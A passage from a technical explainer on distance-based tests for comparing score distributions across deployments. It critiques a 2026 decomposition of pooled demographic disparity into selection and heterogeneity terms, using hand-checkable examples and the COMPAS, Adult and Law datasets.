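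Another extension replaces the kinds with a continuous characteristic. *A Test for Jumps in Metric-Space Conditional Means* (2025) presents a test for abrupt changes in the Fréchet mean or variance at a given value of that characteristic. The test could show, for example, whether employers' score distributions change abruptly at the company size where a law begins to apply.

### Tests built on pairwise distances

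Fréchet means can be hard to compute. Müller and colleagues work with patterns of points in space, for which exact means can be computed only in very small datasets. PERMANOVA, which Anderson introduced in 2001 for ecological data, does not require computing means. For *m* numbers, the sum of squared deviations from the mean equals the sum of squared distances over all pairs, divided by *m*. PERMANOVA uses the same formula with other distances.

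The two shops and two banks form six pairs. The squared distance is 900 between the shops and 900 between the banks. The four pairs of a shop and a bank have squared distances of 100, 100, 1,000 and 1,000. The sums of squares are

total = (900 + 900 + 100 + 100 + 1,000 + 1,000) / 4 = 1,000

within kinds = 900 / 2 + 900 / 2 = 900

between kinds = 1,000 − 900 = 100

These are four times the 250, 225 and 25 found earlier, because they are sums over four deployments instead of averages. To test whether the result could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the labels "shop" and "bank" many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a ratio of between to within at least as large as the observed one.

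PERMANOVA is designed to detect differences in means. When the kinds differ in both size and variance, it can raise too many false alarms or miss real differences. Later versions correct for this. Müller and colleagues add the L-test to detect differences in variance. It applies the idea of Levene's test to half the distance between each pair.

Energy statistics use distances raised to a power. Rizzo and Székely (2010) prove in *DISCO analysis* that for any power above 0 and up to 2, the total dispersion splits exactly into between-sample and within-sample parts. With a power of 2 the split is classical ANOVA, and the between-sample part is zero whenever the means are equal, but with any smaller power it is zero only if the samples are identical.

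The scores at the two shops show the difference, this time with people as the observations. Two people drawn from different shops are equally likely to be 30 or 50 points apart. Two draws from shop 1 are 0 or 20 points apart, and two from shop 2 are 0 or 80 apart. The energy distance is twice the average distance between shops, minus the average distance within shop 1 and the average distance within shop 2.

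| Power of the distance | Between shops | Within shop 1 | Within shop 2 | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,700 | 200 | 3,200 | 2 × 1,700 − 200 − 3,200 = 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 2 × 40 − 10 − 40 = 30 |

Analysts can also apply energy statistics to the W2 distances between whole distributions, as Dubey and Müller did in their simulations. A significant result shows that there is some difference, but the analyst needs another test to identify it.

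| Test | Based on | Differences it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet ANOVA | Fréchet means | Means or variances, without saying which |
| He and colleagues' test | Fréchet means | Means |
| PERMANOVA | Pairwise distances | Means, less reliably if numbers and variances are unequal |
| L-test | Pairwise distances | Variances |
| Energy test, power below 2 | Pairwise distances | Any difference |

### When the between-within identity survives

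In the shops and banks example, the Fréchet means and the pairwise distances gave the same split, as they always do for single-number scores under W2. At any given share *u*, the deployments' quantiles are numbers, so the classical identity holds for them, and it still holds after averaging over all values of *u*. In mathematical terms, quantile functions belong to a Hilbert space, where the rules of flat geometry apply even with infinitely many dimensions.

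Song and Müller (2025), in *Inference for Dispersion and Curvature of Random Objects*, compare the Fréchet variance with half the average squared distance between two objects drawn at random. They prove that the two are equal in flat spaces, and that the Fréchet variance is larger in positively curved spaces, such as the surface of a sphere, and smaller in negatively curved ones. They use this comparison to test for curvature.

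Under W2, distributions of two or more scores per person form a positively curved space. W2 compares two deployments by matching the people in one with those in the other so that their scores are as close as possible overall. When each person has one score, matching people by rank is consistent across all deployments, but with two or more scores, the best matches between different pairs of deployments can contradict each other.

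| | Half the people score | The other half score |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | (70, 50) | (30, 50) |
| Bank 1 | (65, 65) | (35, 35) |
| Shop 2 | (50, 70) | (50, 30) |
| Bank 2 | (35, 65) | (65, 35) |

The closest match at bank 1 for the people at (70, 50) in shop 1 is (65, 65). From there, the closest match at shop 2 is (50, 70), then (35, 65) at bank 2, and then (30, 50) back at shop 1, which is the other half of shop 1.

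This breaks the pairwise formula. Each of the four pairs of a shop and a bank has a squared distance of 5² + 15² = 250. The squared distance is 20² + 20² = 800 between the two shops and 30² = 900 between the two banks. The total sum of squares is (4 × 250 + 800 + 900) / 4 = 675, and the sum within kinds is 800 / 2 + 900 / 2 = 850. The sum between kinds is therefore 675 − 850 = −175, but an amount of variation can't be negative.

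Fréchet variances cannot produce a negative result, because no object has a smaller average squared distance to the shops than the shops' own mean. One Fréchet mean of all four deployments has half its people at (62.5, 55) and half at (37.5, 45). The squared distances from it are 81.25, 106.25, 381.25 and 406.25, so the Fréchet variance is 243.75. Half the average squared distance between two random draws is only 675 / 4 = 168.75. But swapping the two scores gives a second Fréchet mean, with half its people at (55, 62.5) and half at (45, 37.5), so the assumption of a unique mean fails.

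An auditor with one score per person can therefore rely on the between-within identity. With two scores per person, such as a defendant's predicted risks of reoffending and of missing a hearing, the identity still holds for each score separately, but it does not always hold for the two together.

### Counting deployments or counting people

In all the tests that compare deployments, each distribution is one observation, so the sample size is the number of deployments. If three shops and three banks each have 100,000 applicants, the sample size is six. There are only 20 ways to label three of the six as shops, and swapping the two labels gives the same statistic, so a test that shuffles labels cannot produce a p-value below 2 / 20 = 0.10. More applicants would make the estimate of each distribution more precise but would not lower this minimum.

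Collecting a distribution every month does not solve the problem, since months at the same employer are not independent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalized Fréchet Test for Object Data with Unequal Repeated Measurements*, address this dependence in data from medical interns who wore activity trackers for different numbers of days. They show that averaging each person's distributions first can produce too many false positives. Their test keeps the repeated distributions and adds a third component, for differences in how much each person varies from day to day. An auditor could use it to test whether scores are less stable over time at shops than at banks.

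Audits of pooled data instead count people, which produces a different distribution from the Fréchet mean. If the two shops have equally many applicants, pooling them puts a quarter of the applicants at each of 10, 40, 60 and 90. This distribution is a mixture, which averages the shops' cumulative distribution functions, the shares of people at or below each score. The Fréchet mean, usually called the Wasserstein barycenter in this literature, has half its people at 25 and half at 75. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2023) gives the weighted version, in which the barycenter's quantile function, the score at each cumulative share of people, is the weighted average of the separate quantile functions.

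With a cut-off of 80, a quarter of the pooled applicants pass, but nobody in the barycenter does. Both have an average score of 50, but their variances are

mixture: (40² + 10² + 10² + 40²) / 4 = 850

barycenter: 25² = 625

The difference is 225, which is the Fréchet variance of the two shops. The difference equals the Fréchet variance for any single-number scores, if the mixture and the barycenter use the same weights. At each share *u*, the average of the squared quantiles exceeds the square of the average quantile by the variance of the quantiles, and averaging this variance over *u* gives the Fréchet variance. The mixture and the barycenter are therefore the same only when every deployment has the same score distribution.

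Fairness researchers use both mixtures and barycenters. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* (2023) defines demographic parity by comparing each group's outcomes with the mixture of all groups, and contrasts this with work that uses barycenters. A pooled gap is a difference between two mixtures, one for each demographic group, while the exact between-within identity for score distributions concerns barycenters. The decomposition Charpentier and colleagues proposed in 2026 has a term for mixtures and a term for barycenters.

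## How does the 2026 decomposition of pooled disparity work?

In February 2026, Charpentier and colleagues proposed splitting G2, a measure of the disparity between demographic groups in the pooled data, into three terms. They attribute the mixture term, V_mix, to selection and the barycenter term, V_bar, to heterogeneity. The third term, R, is the remainder.

### What G2 measures

To calculate G2, an auditor pools each group's scores over all deployments, which gives one distribution per group. G2 is the Fréchet variance of these distributions, with each group weighted by its share of the population. It is zero only if the pooled distributions are identical, which is the strict form of demographic parity.

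With two groups the formula is short. Let *a* be the share of group 0. The barycenter of the two distributions lies on the path between them, at a distance of (1 − *a*)W2 from group 0 and *a*W2 from group 1. Then

G2 = *a*(1 − *a*)²W2² + (1 − *a*)*a*²W2² = *a*(1 − *a*)W2²

so G2 is the product of the two shares and the squared distance. Suppose the groups are equally large and group 0 scores 10 points higher at every rank. Then W2² = 100 and G2 = 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. If group 1 made up only 5% of the population, G2 would be 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.75, although the gap would still be 10 points. An auditor should therefore not compare G2 between populations with different group shares without also looking at W2.

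### Why use a squared distance?

The main argument for this measure comes from fair regression, which studies how to predict a number, such as a salary, while satisfying a fairness condition. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) independently proved that the Fréchet variance of the groups' score distributions equals the accuracy that must be given up to achieve demographic parity.

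The proof by Le Gouic and colleagues starts from the prediction with the lowest mean squared error, which is the average outcome among people with the same characteristics and group. Any other predictor's mean squared error is larger by exactly the average squared difference between its predictions and these best ones. Within a group, switching to another predictor pairs each person's best prediction with a new one, and W2² between the two distributions is the smallest average squared difference that any pairing can achieve. Parity requires every group to have the same distribution of predictions. The extra error is therefore at least the weighted average of the squared W2 distances from the groups' best-prediction distributions to that common distribution, and the smallest possible value of this average is the Fréchet variance.

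Ranking each person within their own group and giving them the barycenter's score at that rank achieves this minimum. In the example with a 10-point gap and equal groups, everyone in group 0 loses 5 points and everyone in group 1 gains 5, so the average squared change is 25, which is G2. Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries, where a candidate's fair salary is a weighted average of their own market salary and that of the person at the same rank in the other group.

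The result assumes that the predictor can use each person's group, that the score distributions have no ties, and that the original scores are the best possible predictions. A deployed tool rarely meets the last condition. When it doesn't, G2 is still the smallest average squared change to its scores that would produce parity, but it is not necessarily a loss of accuracy. If the tool underestimates one group, for example, closing the gap could make it more accurate. Le Gouic and colleagues note that their formula does not give the extra error rate for yes-or-no predictions, because it compares a binary decision with a probability.

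Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, compare the measure with two common alternatives. Total variation is the largest difference between two groups in the probability of any set of scores, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between their cumulative distribution functions. If everyone in one group scores 50 and everyone in the other scores 51, both alternatives equal 1, their maximum. They also equal 1 if the scores are 0 and 100, whereas W2² rises from 1 to 10,000. W2² is therefore a better guide to the size of a difference in scores, but even a one-point difference can put the two groups on opposite sides of a cut-off, such as 50.5 in the first case.

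Because G2 depends on the squared gap, a vendor that reports a 50% lower G2 may also have closed less than a third of the gap. In the 10-point example, G2 halves when the gap shrinks to 7.07 points, since 7.07² is about 50. This moves each person's score by 1.46 points, for an average squared change of 2.1. Removing the gap entirely would move each score by 5 points, for an average squared change of 25. Chzhen and Schreuder prove in general that halving the disparity reduces accuracy by less than a tenth as much as removing it does.

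*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) still uses the measure, but applies it among people with the same underlying ability and then averages over ability levels. It does this because comparable people can be treated unfairly even when there is parity between whole groups.

### Splitting G2 into three terms

For each group, the decomposition compares two ways of combining the group's distributions from the different deployments: a mixture, and a barycenter, which averages their quantile functions. Both weight each deployment by the share of the group found there.

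For a given group and rank, let *M* be the score in the group's mixture and *B* the score in its barycenter. Let *C* be the score at that rank in the overall centre, which is the weighted average of the groups' mixture scores. G2 is the average of (*M* − *C*)² over all ranks and groups. Adding and subtracting *B* gives

*M* − *C* = (*M* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

and squaring both sides gives

(*M* − *C*)² = (*M* − *B*)² + (*B* − *C*)² + 2(*M* − *B*)(*B* − *C*)

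The last step is to average each part over the ranks, and then over the groups in proportion to their size:

G2 = V_mix + V_bar + R

V_mix is the average squared distance between each group's mixture and its barycenter. V_bar is the average squared distance between the groups' barycenters and the overall centre. R is the average of the cross products.

In a simple example, two groups of equal size apply to employers A and B, and all members of a group who apply to the same employer get the same score.

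| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50% of the group, score 80 | 50% of the group, score 40 |
| Group 1 | 25% of the group, score 60 | 75% of the group, score 20 |

Group 0's barycenter has a score of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 at every rank, and group 1's has a score of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. The mixtures keep the original scores. Dividing each group into quarters, from lowest to highest score, gives

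| | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, mixture (*M*) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Group 0, barycenter (*B*) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Group 1, mixture (*M*) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Group 1, barycenter (*B*) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Overall centre (*C*) | 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The terms follow from these numbers.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Average |
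|---|---|---|---|
| (*M* − *C*)² | (10² + 10² + 30² + 10²) / 4 = 300 | (10² + 10² + 30² + 10²) / 4 = 300 | G2 = 300 |
| (*M* − *B*)² | (20² + 20² + 20² + 20²) / 4 = 400 | (10² + 10² + 10² + 30²) / 4 = 300 | V_mix = 350 |
| (*B* − *C*)² | (30² + 30² + 10² + 10²) / 4 = 500 | (0² + 0² + 20² + 40²) / 4 = 500 | V_bar = 500 |
| 2(*M* − *B*)(*B* − *C*) | 2 × (−600 − 600 + 200 − 200) / 4 = −600 | 2 × (0 + 0 + 200 − 1,200) / 4 = −500 | R = −550 |

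The three terms add up to G2 (350 + 500 − 550 = 300), but V_mix and V_bar are each larger than G2, so an auditor cannot report them as percentages of the disparity.

### Why the remainder does not vanish

The cross term in classical analysis of variance vanishes because, within each deployment, it multiplies deviations that sum to zero by a constant. Here, the differences *M* − *B* still sum to zero over the ranks, because a group's mixture and barycenter have the same average score. For group 0 they are −20, −20, 20 and 20. But the multiplier *B* − *C* changes from rank to rank. For group 0 it is 30, 30, 10 and −10, so the negative products outweigh the positive ones.

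The multiplier changes because *C* is an average of mixtures, and mixtures are more spread out than barycenters. In the example, group 0's barycenter lies above the overall centre at low ranks and below it at the highest ranks, while the mixture deviates from the barycenter in the opposite direction. The remainder is therefore negative and cancels much of the other two terms. Charpentier and colleagues note that the remainder can also be positive and add to them.

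They do limit its size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average product cannot exceed the product of the two root-mean-square values, so

|R| ≤ 2√(V_mix × V_bar)

and therefore

(√V_mix − √V_bar)² ≤ G2 ≤ (√V_mix + √V_bar)²

R must be zero if either V_mix or V_bar is zero. Otherwise the bounds can be very wide. With V_mix = 350 and V_bar = 500, R can be between −837 and 837, so G2 can be between 13 and 1,687. An auditor also cannot use the bounds to infer the pooled disparity from local audits, because V_mix and V_bar require data from all the deployments, and anyone with those data can calculate G2 directly.

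The exact identity depends on squared distances. For W1, the average absolute difference between quantile functions, Charpentier and colleagues give only bounds. Under W1, the pooled disparity is at least the difference between the two corresponding terms and at most their sum.

### Special cases and the authors' recipe

A corollary describes what happens to the terms when scores satisfy certain independence conditions.

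| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Within each group, scores do not depend on the deployment | V_mix = 0 and G2 = V_bar |
| Within each deployment, scores do not depend on the group | Any pooled disparity comes from differences in how the groups spread over deployments, and G2 = 0 if they spread in the same proportions |
| Both of the above | G2 = 0 |

If a group's scores have the same distribution in every deployment, its mixture and barycenter are identical, so V_mix and R are both zero. If there is parity within each deployment, only a composition effect remains, as in the running example. The corollary does not specify how the disparity is divided between V_mix and V_bar in this case.

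The diagnostic recipe goes further than the corollary. If V_mix dominates, Charpentier and colleagues read the pooled gap as "primarily driven by selection/composition effects". If V_bar dominates, they read it as "primarily driven by cross-silo heterogeneity within groups". This second reading fits badly with the case where no group's scores differ between deployments, yet V_bar is the whole disparity.

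In the 2026 decomposition, V_mix is meant to capture how deployments with different scores affect a group's pooled distribution, because it measures the difference between pooling people and averaging quantile functions. V_bar is meant to capture a structural component, the disparity that remains after each mixture is replaced by its barycenter. The recipe sets no threshold for when a term "dominates", and it does not use R in the diagnosis. In the worked example, V_bar is 500 and V_mix is 350, while R is larger in absolute value than either.

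### One report from each deployment

Each deployment sends the audit server the number of people it has from each group and *k* quantiles of that group's scores, rather than individual scores. The quantiles are at evenly spaced levels, (1 − ½)/*k*, (2 − ½)/*k* and so on. With *k* = 4, they are the scores at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%.

The server treats each reported quantile as representing an equal share of that deployment's people in the group. It puts the reported quantiles from all the deployments into one list, sorts them by score and reads off the mixture's quantiles at the same levels. For the barycenter, it takes the weighted average of the deployments' quantiles at each level. G2, V_mix, V_bar and R then follow from the same sums as in the worked example.

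Suppose 80 members of a group applied to employer A, which reports scores of 50 at the 25% level and 70 at the 75% level. The other 20 applied to employer B, which reports 10 and 30 at the same levels. The server reconstructs the group as 10 people at 10, 10 at 30, 40 at 50 and 40 at 70. In order of score, the 25th person is at 50 and the 75th is at 70, so these are the mixture's quantiles. The barycenter's quantiles are 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62.

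With only two quantile levels, the mixture's quantiles are the same as A's and don't reflect the people at B. Using ten levels would add quantiles at 5% and 15%, which would reflect them. The decomposition therefore needs a finer grid when a minority of a group is at an unusual deployment.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that the typical error in the estimate of G2 is at most of the order

1/*k* + √(log *k* / *n*_min)

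where *n*_min is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and deployment. The 1/*k* part comes from the limited number of quantiles, and the other part comes from estimating the quantiles from a sample. If *n*_min is 100 and *k* is 50, the parts are 0.02 and 0.20, ignoring constants, so reporting more quantiles would help little. The result assumes that scores lie in a limited range and that their density has an upper limit and stays above zero throughout that range. It is also pessimistic if the smallest combination contains only a small share of its group, since its quantiles then have little weight in the mixture.

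The authors recommend between 25 and 100 quantiles. With two groups, each deployment sends 2(*k* + 1) numbers, so five deployments with 50 quantiles would send 510 numbers in total. The server can improve accuracy without more data by joining the quantiles with straight lines and integrating exactly. For smooth distributions, this reduces the grid error from the order of 1/*k* to 1/*k*².

Sending summaries limits what the server learns, but Charpentier and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any given release. Quantiles without added noise do not meet this standard. If a deployment has only one applicant from a group, for example, every quantile it reports for that group is that person's score.

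The paper suggests withholding results for small groups, adding noise, or using secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the deployments' messages. Secure aggregation would require changing the protocol, because the server has to sort the deployments' separate quantiles and cannot recover them from a sum. Deployments could instead count how many people score below each of a fixed set of values, since those counts can be added up.

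Other researchers have developed some of the missing pieces. *Differentially Private Federated Quantiles with the Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism* presents two algorithms that estimate quantiles of data held by many clients, with differential privacy and secure aggregation. Either algorithm could estimate G2 if run once for each group, but splitting G2 would also require the weighted averages of the deployments' own quantiles. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, give formal guarantees for the related task of training a classifier under a limit on demographic disparity when the data are spread over several servers. They find that privacy worsens the classifier's performance beyond the loss due to the fairness limit.

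### The COMPAS experiment

The main experiment uses COMPAS, a risk score from the US criminal justice system, and data published by the news organisation ProPublica. After filtering, the data cover 3,696 African-American and 2,454 Caucasian people. COMPAS gives each person a whole number from 1 to 10, and Charpentier and colleagues subtract a random number between 0 and 1 from each score to break ties. The average score is then 4.87 for African-American people and 3.23 for Caucasian people. Within two years, 51% of the African-American people and 39% of the Caucasian people reoffended.

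The distance W2 between the groups is 1.7813 points, and the groups make up 60.1% and 39.9% of the data, so the pooled disparity is

0.601 × 0.399 × 1.7813² = 0.761

The paper's more precise figure is 0.7609. Most of it reflects the 1.6357-point difference in average scores, the square of which is 84% of W2². The rest comes from differences in the shape of the distributions.

The paper then divided the same people among five artificial deployments in three ways. Under random allocation, a person's deployment did not depend on their score. Under positive selection, people with higher scores tended to go to higher-numbered deployments, regardless of their group. Under negative selection, one group followed this pattern and the other the reverse. The table shows the disparity within each deployment.

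| Allocation | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Deployment 4 | Deployment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Positive selection | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Negative selection | 7.47 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 11.58 |

The pooled disparity is 0.7609 in all three cases, because nobody's score or group changes. Only the deployments do.

Eight people are enough to reproduce the effect. Group 0 has scores of 2, 8, 8 and 8, and group 1 has scores of 2, 2, 2 and 8. When the scores are matched from lowest to highest, the groups differ by 0, 6, 6 and 0 points. The mean squared difference, W2², is therefore 18, and the pooled disparity is 18 / 4 = 4.5.

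| Allocation | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Local disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores to 1, high scores to 2 | Group 0: 2; group 1: 2, 2, 2 | Group 0: 8, 8, 8; group 1: 8 | 0 and 0 |
| The same for group 0, the reverse for group 1 | Group 0: 2; group 1: 8 | Group 0: 8, 8, 8; group 1: 2, 2, 2 | 9 and 9 |

Positive selection puts people with similar scores in the same deployment, so the groups look alike within each one. Negative selection puts one group's low scorers with the other group's high scorers. In the COMPAS data, negative selection produces differences in average score between the groups of 5.6 points in deployment 1 and 6.8 points in deployment 5, on a 10-point scale. These differences must run in opposite directions, although the paper gives only their absolute size. Two auditors who each saw only one of these deployments would therefore reach opposite conclusions about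 which group the tool strongly favours.

The paper labels its positive-selection results inconsistently, which makes them harder to interpret. The main text introduces these values as the outcome of random allocation, but the table's caption and the appendix attribute them to positive selection. The difference matters because under random allocation the local disparities are close to the pooled one, so a local audit would not be very misleading.

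The paper's description of the allocation also does not match its counts. Charpentier and colleagues write that the number of people from each group in each deployment is the same under all three allocations, so only the link between score and deployment changes. A random allocation would put about 739 African-American and 491 Caucasian people in each deployment. Under positive selection, the paper's counts rise across deployments from 535 to 898 for African-American people and fall from 695 to 295 for Caucasian people.

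The average scores confirm that the groups are spread differently across deployments. If they were spread in the same proportions, the pooled gap in average scores would be a weighted average of the local gaps and could not exceed the largest of them. Under positive selection, the pooled gap is 1.64 points and the largest local gap is 1.10, so part of the pooled gap must be a composition effect, as in the example with eight people.

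### Accuracy of the estimates, and two more datasets

With a few dozen quantiles per group, the estimates from the deployments' reports came close to the COMPAS value calculated from the full data. Bringing the estimate within 1% of that value in at least 95% of simulated allocations required a larger *k* when scores and deployments were linked, and also when there were more deployments, since each then had fewer people. In a separate test on 10,000 simulated people, the estimates again settled after a few dozen quantiles.

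Charpentier and colleagues repeated the allocation exercise on two standard datasets, comparing Black and white people in both. In each, the score is a probability predicted without using race. For Adult, which comes from US census records, it is the probability of earning more than $50,000. For Law, which follows US law students, it is the probability of passing the bar exam.

| | Pooled disparity | Local, random | Local, positive selection | Local, negative selection |
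|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.7609 | 0.66 to 0.88 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 0.25 to 11.58 |
| Adult | 0.0029 | 0.0022 to 0.0035 | 0.0001 to 0.0013 | 0.0008 to 0.0501 |
| Law | 0.0036 | 0.0030 to 0.0043 | 0.0000 to 0.0071 | 0.0000 to 0.0202 |

The Adult and Law values are small partly because the scores in those datasets run from 0 to 1. Dividing the COMPAS scores by 10 would reduce the COMPAS pooled disparity to 0.0076.

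Adult follows the same pattern as COMPAS, but Law does not fully. Under positive selection, one Law deployment has a disparity of 0.0071, twice the pooled value, even though its groups are closer together than in the pooled data (W2 is 0.21 instead of 0.25). This happens because the formula multiplies W2² by the product of the group shares, which is larger in this deployment. Dividing each disparity by W2² gives a product of about 0.06 for the pooled data and 0.16 for the deployment, so Black students make up about 6% of the whole dataset but 20% of the deployment. An auditor who ranked deployments by disparity alone would have rated this one worse than the population as a whole.

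In their abstract, Charpentier and colleagues conclude that a few dozen quantiles are enough to recover the pooled disparity and "diagnose its sources". Their experiments support the claim about recovery. However, they report no values of V_mix, V_bar or R for any of the three datasets, so readers cannot check whether the recipe would have detected the selection they built into the data.

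## Do the terms of the 2026 decomposition identify selection and heterogeneity?

The recipe treats a dominant V_mix as a sign of selection and a dominant V_bar as a sign of heterogeneity, but real data could not show whether it is right. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing decisions about people in different places, explains that real data cannot show how often an audit is right because nobody knows whether a real decision system is fair. It instead tests the audit on artificial cities, where the system is made fair in some and unfair in others, and counts how often the audit can tell which is which.

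The same approach works here on a smaller scale, with the five cases below, whose causes are known and whose calculations are short enough to check by hand. Because the recipe sets no threshold for dominance, the larger term counts as dominant.

### Five cases with known causes

In the running example, the whole gap between the groups comes from selection. Employer A selects 60% of its applicants and employer B selects 20%. 80% of group 0 apply to A, but only 20% of group 1 do.

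If selected applicants score 1 and rejected applicants score 0, A's quantile function is 0 up to rank 0.4 and 1 above it, and B's changes from 0 to 1 at rank 0.8. The quantile function of group 0's mixture changes at 0.48, because 52% of the group are selected, and that of group 1's mixture changes at 0.72. Each group's barycenter averages the quantile functions of A and B, weighted by the group's share at each, so between ranks 0.4 and 0.8 it equals the group's share at A.

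| Ranks | 0 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, mixture (*M*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 0, barycenter (*B*) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Group 1, mixture (*M*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 1, barycenter (*B*) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Overall centre (*C*) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each squared difference by the width of its column gives, for group 0,

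G2: 0.24 × 0.5² = 0.060

V_mix: 0.08 × 0.8² + 0.24 × 0.2² + 0.08 × 0.2² = 0.064

V_bar: 0.08 × 0.8² + 0.24 × 0.3² + 0.08 × 0.2² = 0.076

R: 2 × (−0.08 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.08 × 0.2 × 0.2) = −0.080

The four numbers are the same for Group 1, so they are also the averages. V_bar is larger than V_mix, so the recipe leads to a diagnosis of heterogeneity in a case that is all selection.

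Now let half of each group apply to each employer. Both groups have a pooled rate of 40%, so there is no disparity and each mixture equals the overall centre. The barycenters are 0.5 between ranks 0.4 and 0.8, where the mixtures are 0 or 1. V_mix and V_bar are both 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1, and R is −0.2.

In a third case, both employers select 52% of group 0 and 28% of group 1, so where people apply doesn't affect their chances, and the whole gap exists within each deployment. Within each group, the mixture equals the barycenter, so V_mix and R are zero and V_bar equals G2, which is again 0.060.

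In the paper's own example, one deployment rejects everybody and the other accepts everybody. With group means one standard deviation below and above zero, the acceptance rates are 15.9% and 84.1%. With equally large groups, G2 is 0.25 × 0.683 = 0.171. Each group's barycenter is constant at its acceptance rate, so V_mix is 0.159 × 0.841 = 0.134. For group 0, the squared distance from the barycenter to the overall centre is

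0.159 × 0.159² + 0.683 × 0.341² + 0.159 × 0.841² = 0.196

and group 1 gives the same, by symmetry.

In the last case, scores are continuous. For both groups, scores at A follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores at B follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Group 0 again sends 80% of its applicants to A, and group 1 sends 20%. A formula in *Risk Measures Estimation Under Wasserstein Barycenter* (2020) gives the barycenter of several bell curves as another bell curve, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. The barycenter therefore has mean 0.8 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for both.

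The mixtures are wider. *Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) proves that when sources differ only in their means, pooling increases the variance and the barycenter does not. Here the pooled variance is 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 1.16, so the standard deviation is 1.077. Ignoring a slight skew,

G2 ≈ 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.090

V_mix ≈ 0.077² = 0.006

V_bar ≈ 0.3² + 0.077² = 0.096

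R ≈ 0.090 − 0.006 − 0.096 = −0.012

| Case | Source of the disparity | G2 | V_mix | V_bar | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Selection | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.076 | −0.080 |
| Same employers, groups split evenly | No disparity | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.200 |
| Both employers select 52% and 28% | Gaps inside deployments | 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 | 0 |
| The paper's own example | Selection | 0.171 | 0.134 | 0.196 | −0.159 |
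| Bell curves | Selection | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.096 | −0.012 |

V_bar is larger than V_mix in all three cases of pure selection. In the running example the margin is small, and a cautious auditor might say that neither term dominates. With the bell curves, V_bar is about 15 times V_mix, which is dominance by any sensible threshold. The problem gets worse as the differences between deployments shrink. If the means at A and B were only half a standard deviation apart, V_bar would be more than 50 times V_mix.

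### Where the gap in means goes

The bell curves give such a lopsided result because a group's mixture and its barycenter always have the same mean.

The barycenter and the mixture have the same mean. A distribution's mean is the average of its quantile function over all ranks. At every rank, the barycenter's quantile is the weighted average of the deployments' quantiles, so its mean is the weighted average of the deployments' means. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) derives the same result. The mixture's mean is also the weighted average of the deployments' means, with the same weights, which are the shares of the group at each deployment. This equality is well known in forecasting. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares the two operations as ways of combining expert forecasts and finds that they give the same mean but that averaging quantiles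 gives a lower variance.

*M* − *B* therefore averages to zero over the ranks for each group. V_mix is built from *M* − *B*, so it contains none of the difference between the groups' average scores.

For V_bar, split *B* − *C* into a constant and a remainder. The constant is the group's mean minus the overall mean, and the remainder averages to zero. When we square the sum and average it over the ranks, the cross term vanishes, as in classical analysis of variance. If group 0 makes up a share *a* of the population and *g* is the gap between the group means, then

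V_bar = *a*(1 − *a*)*g*² + a part that depends only on shape

R does not depend on the gap in means either, because it multiplies *M* − *B*, which averages to zero, by *B* − *C*, so the constant in *B* − *C* drops out. If a vendor adds 5 points to the score of everyone in group 0 at every deployment, V_mix and R do not change, and any change in G2 comes from V_bar.

The squared gap between the groups' averages goes into V_bar whether the averages differ because employers treat the groups differently or because the groups applied to different employers.

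How much this matters depends on the data. For the bell curves, the gap in means accounts for almost all of G2. For yes-or-no decisions it accounts for a smaller share, because G2 is proportional to the gap in selection rates and the mean part is proportional to the square of that gap. In the running example, the mean part is 0.25 × 0.24² = 0.014, about a quarter of G2, so V_mix can be almost as large as V_bar.

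The COMPAS data are closer to the bell curves. The groups' average scores differ by 1.6357 points, so V_bar must be at least

0.601 × 0.399 × 1.6357² = 0.64

out of a pooled disparity of 0.76. This holds however anyone divides the people among deployments, since the division doesn't change the group averages.

### Stronger selection can lower V_mix

The level of V_mix is hard to interpret, and the running example shows that V_mix can also fall as selection increases. The table keeps the two employers as they are and varies only how the groups apply.

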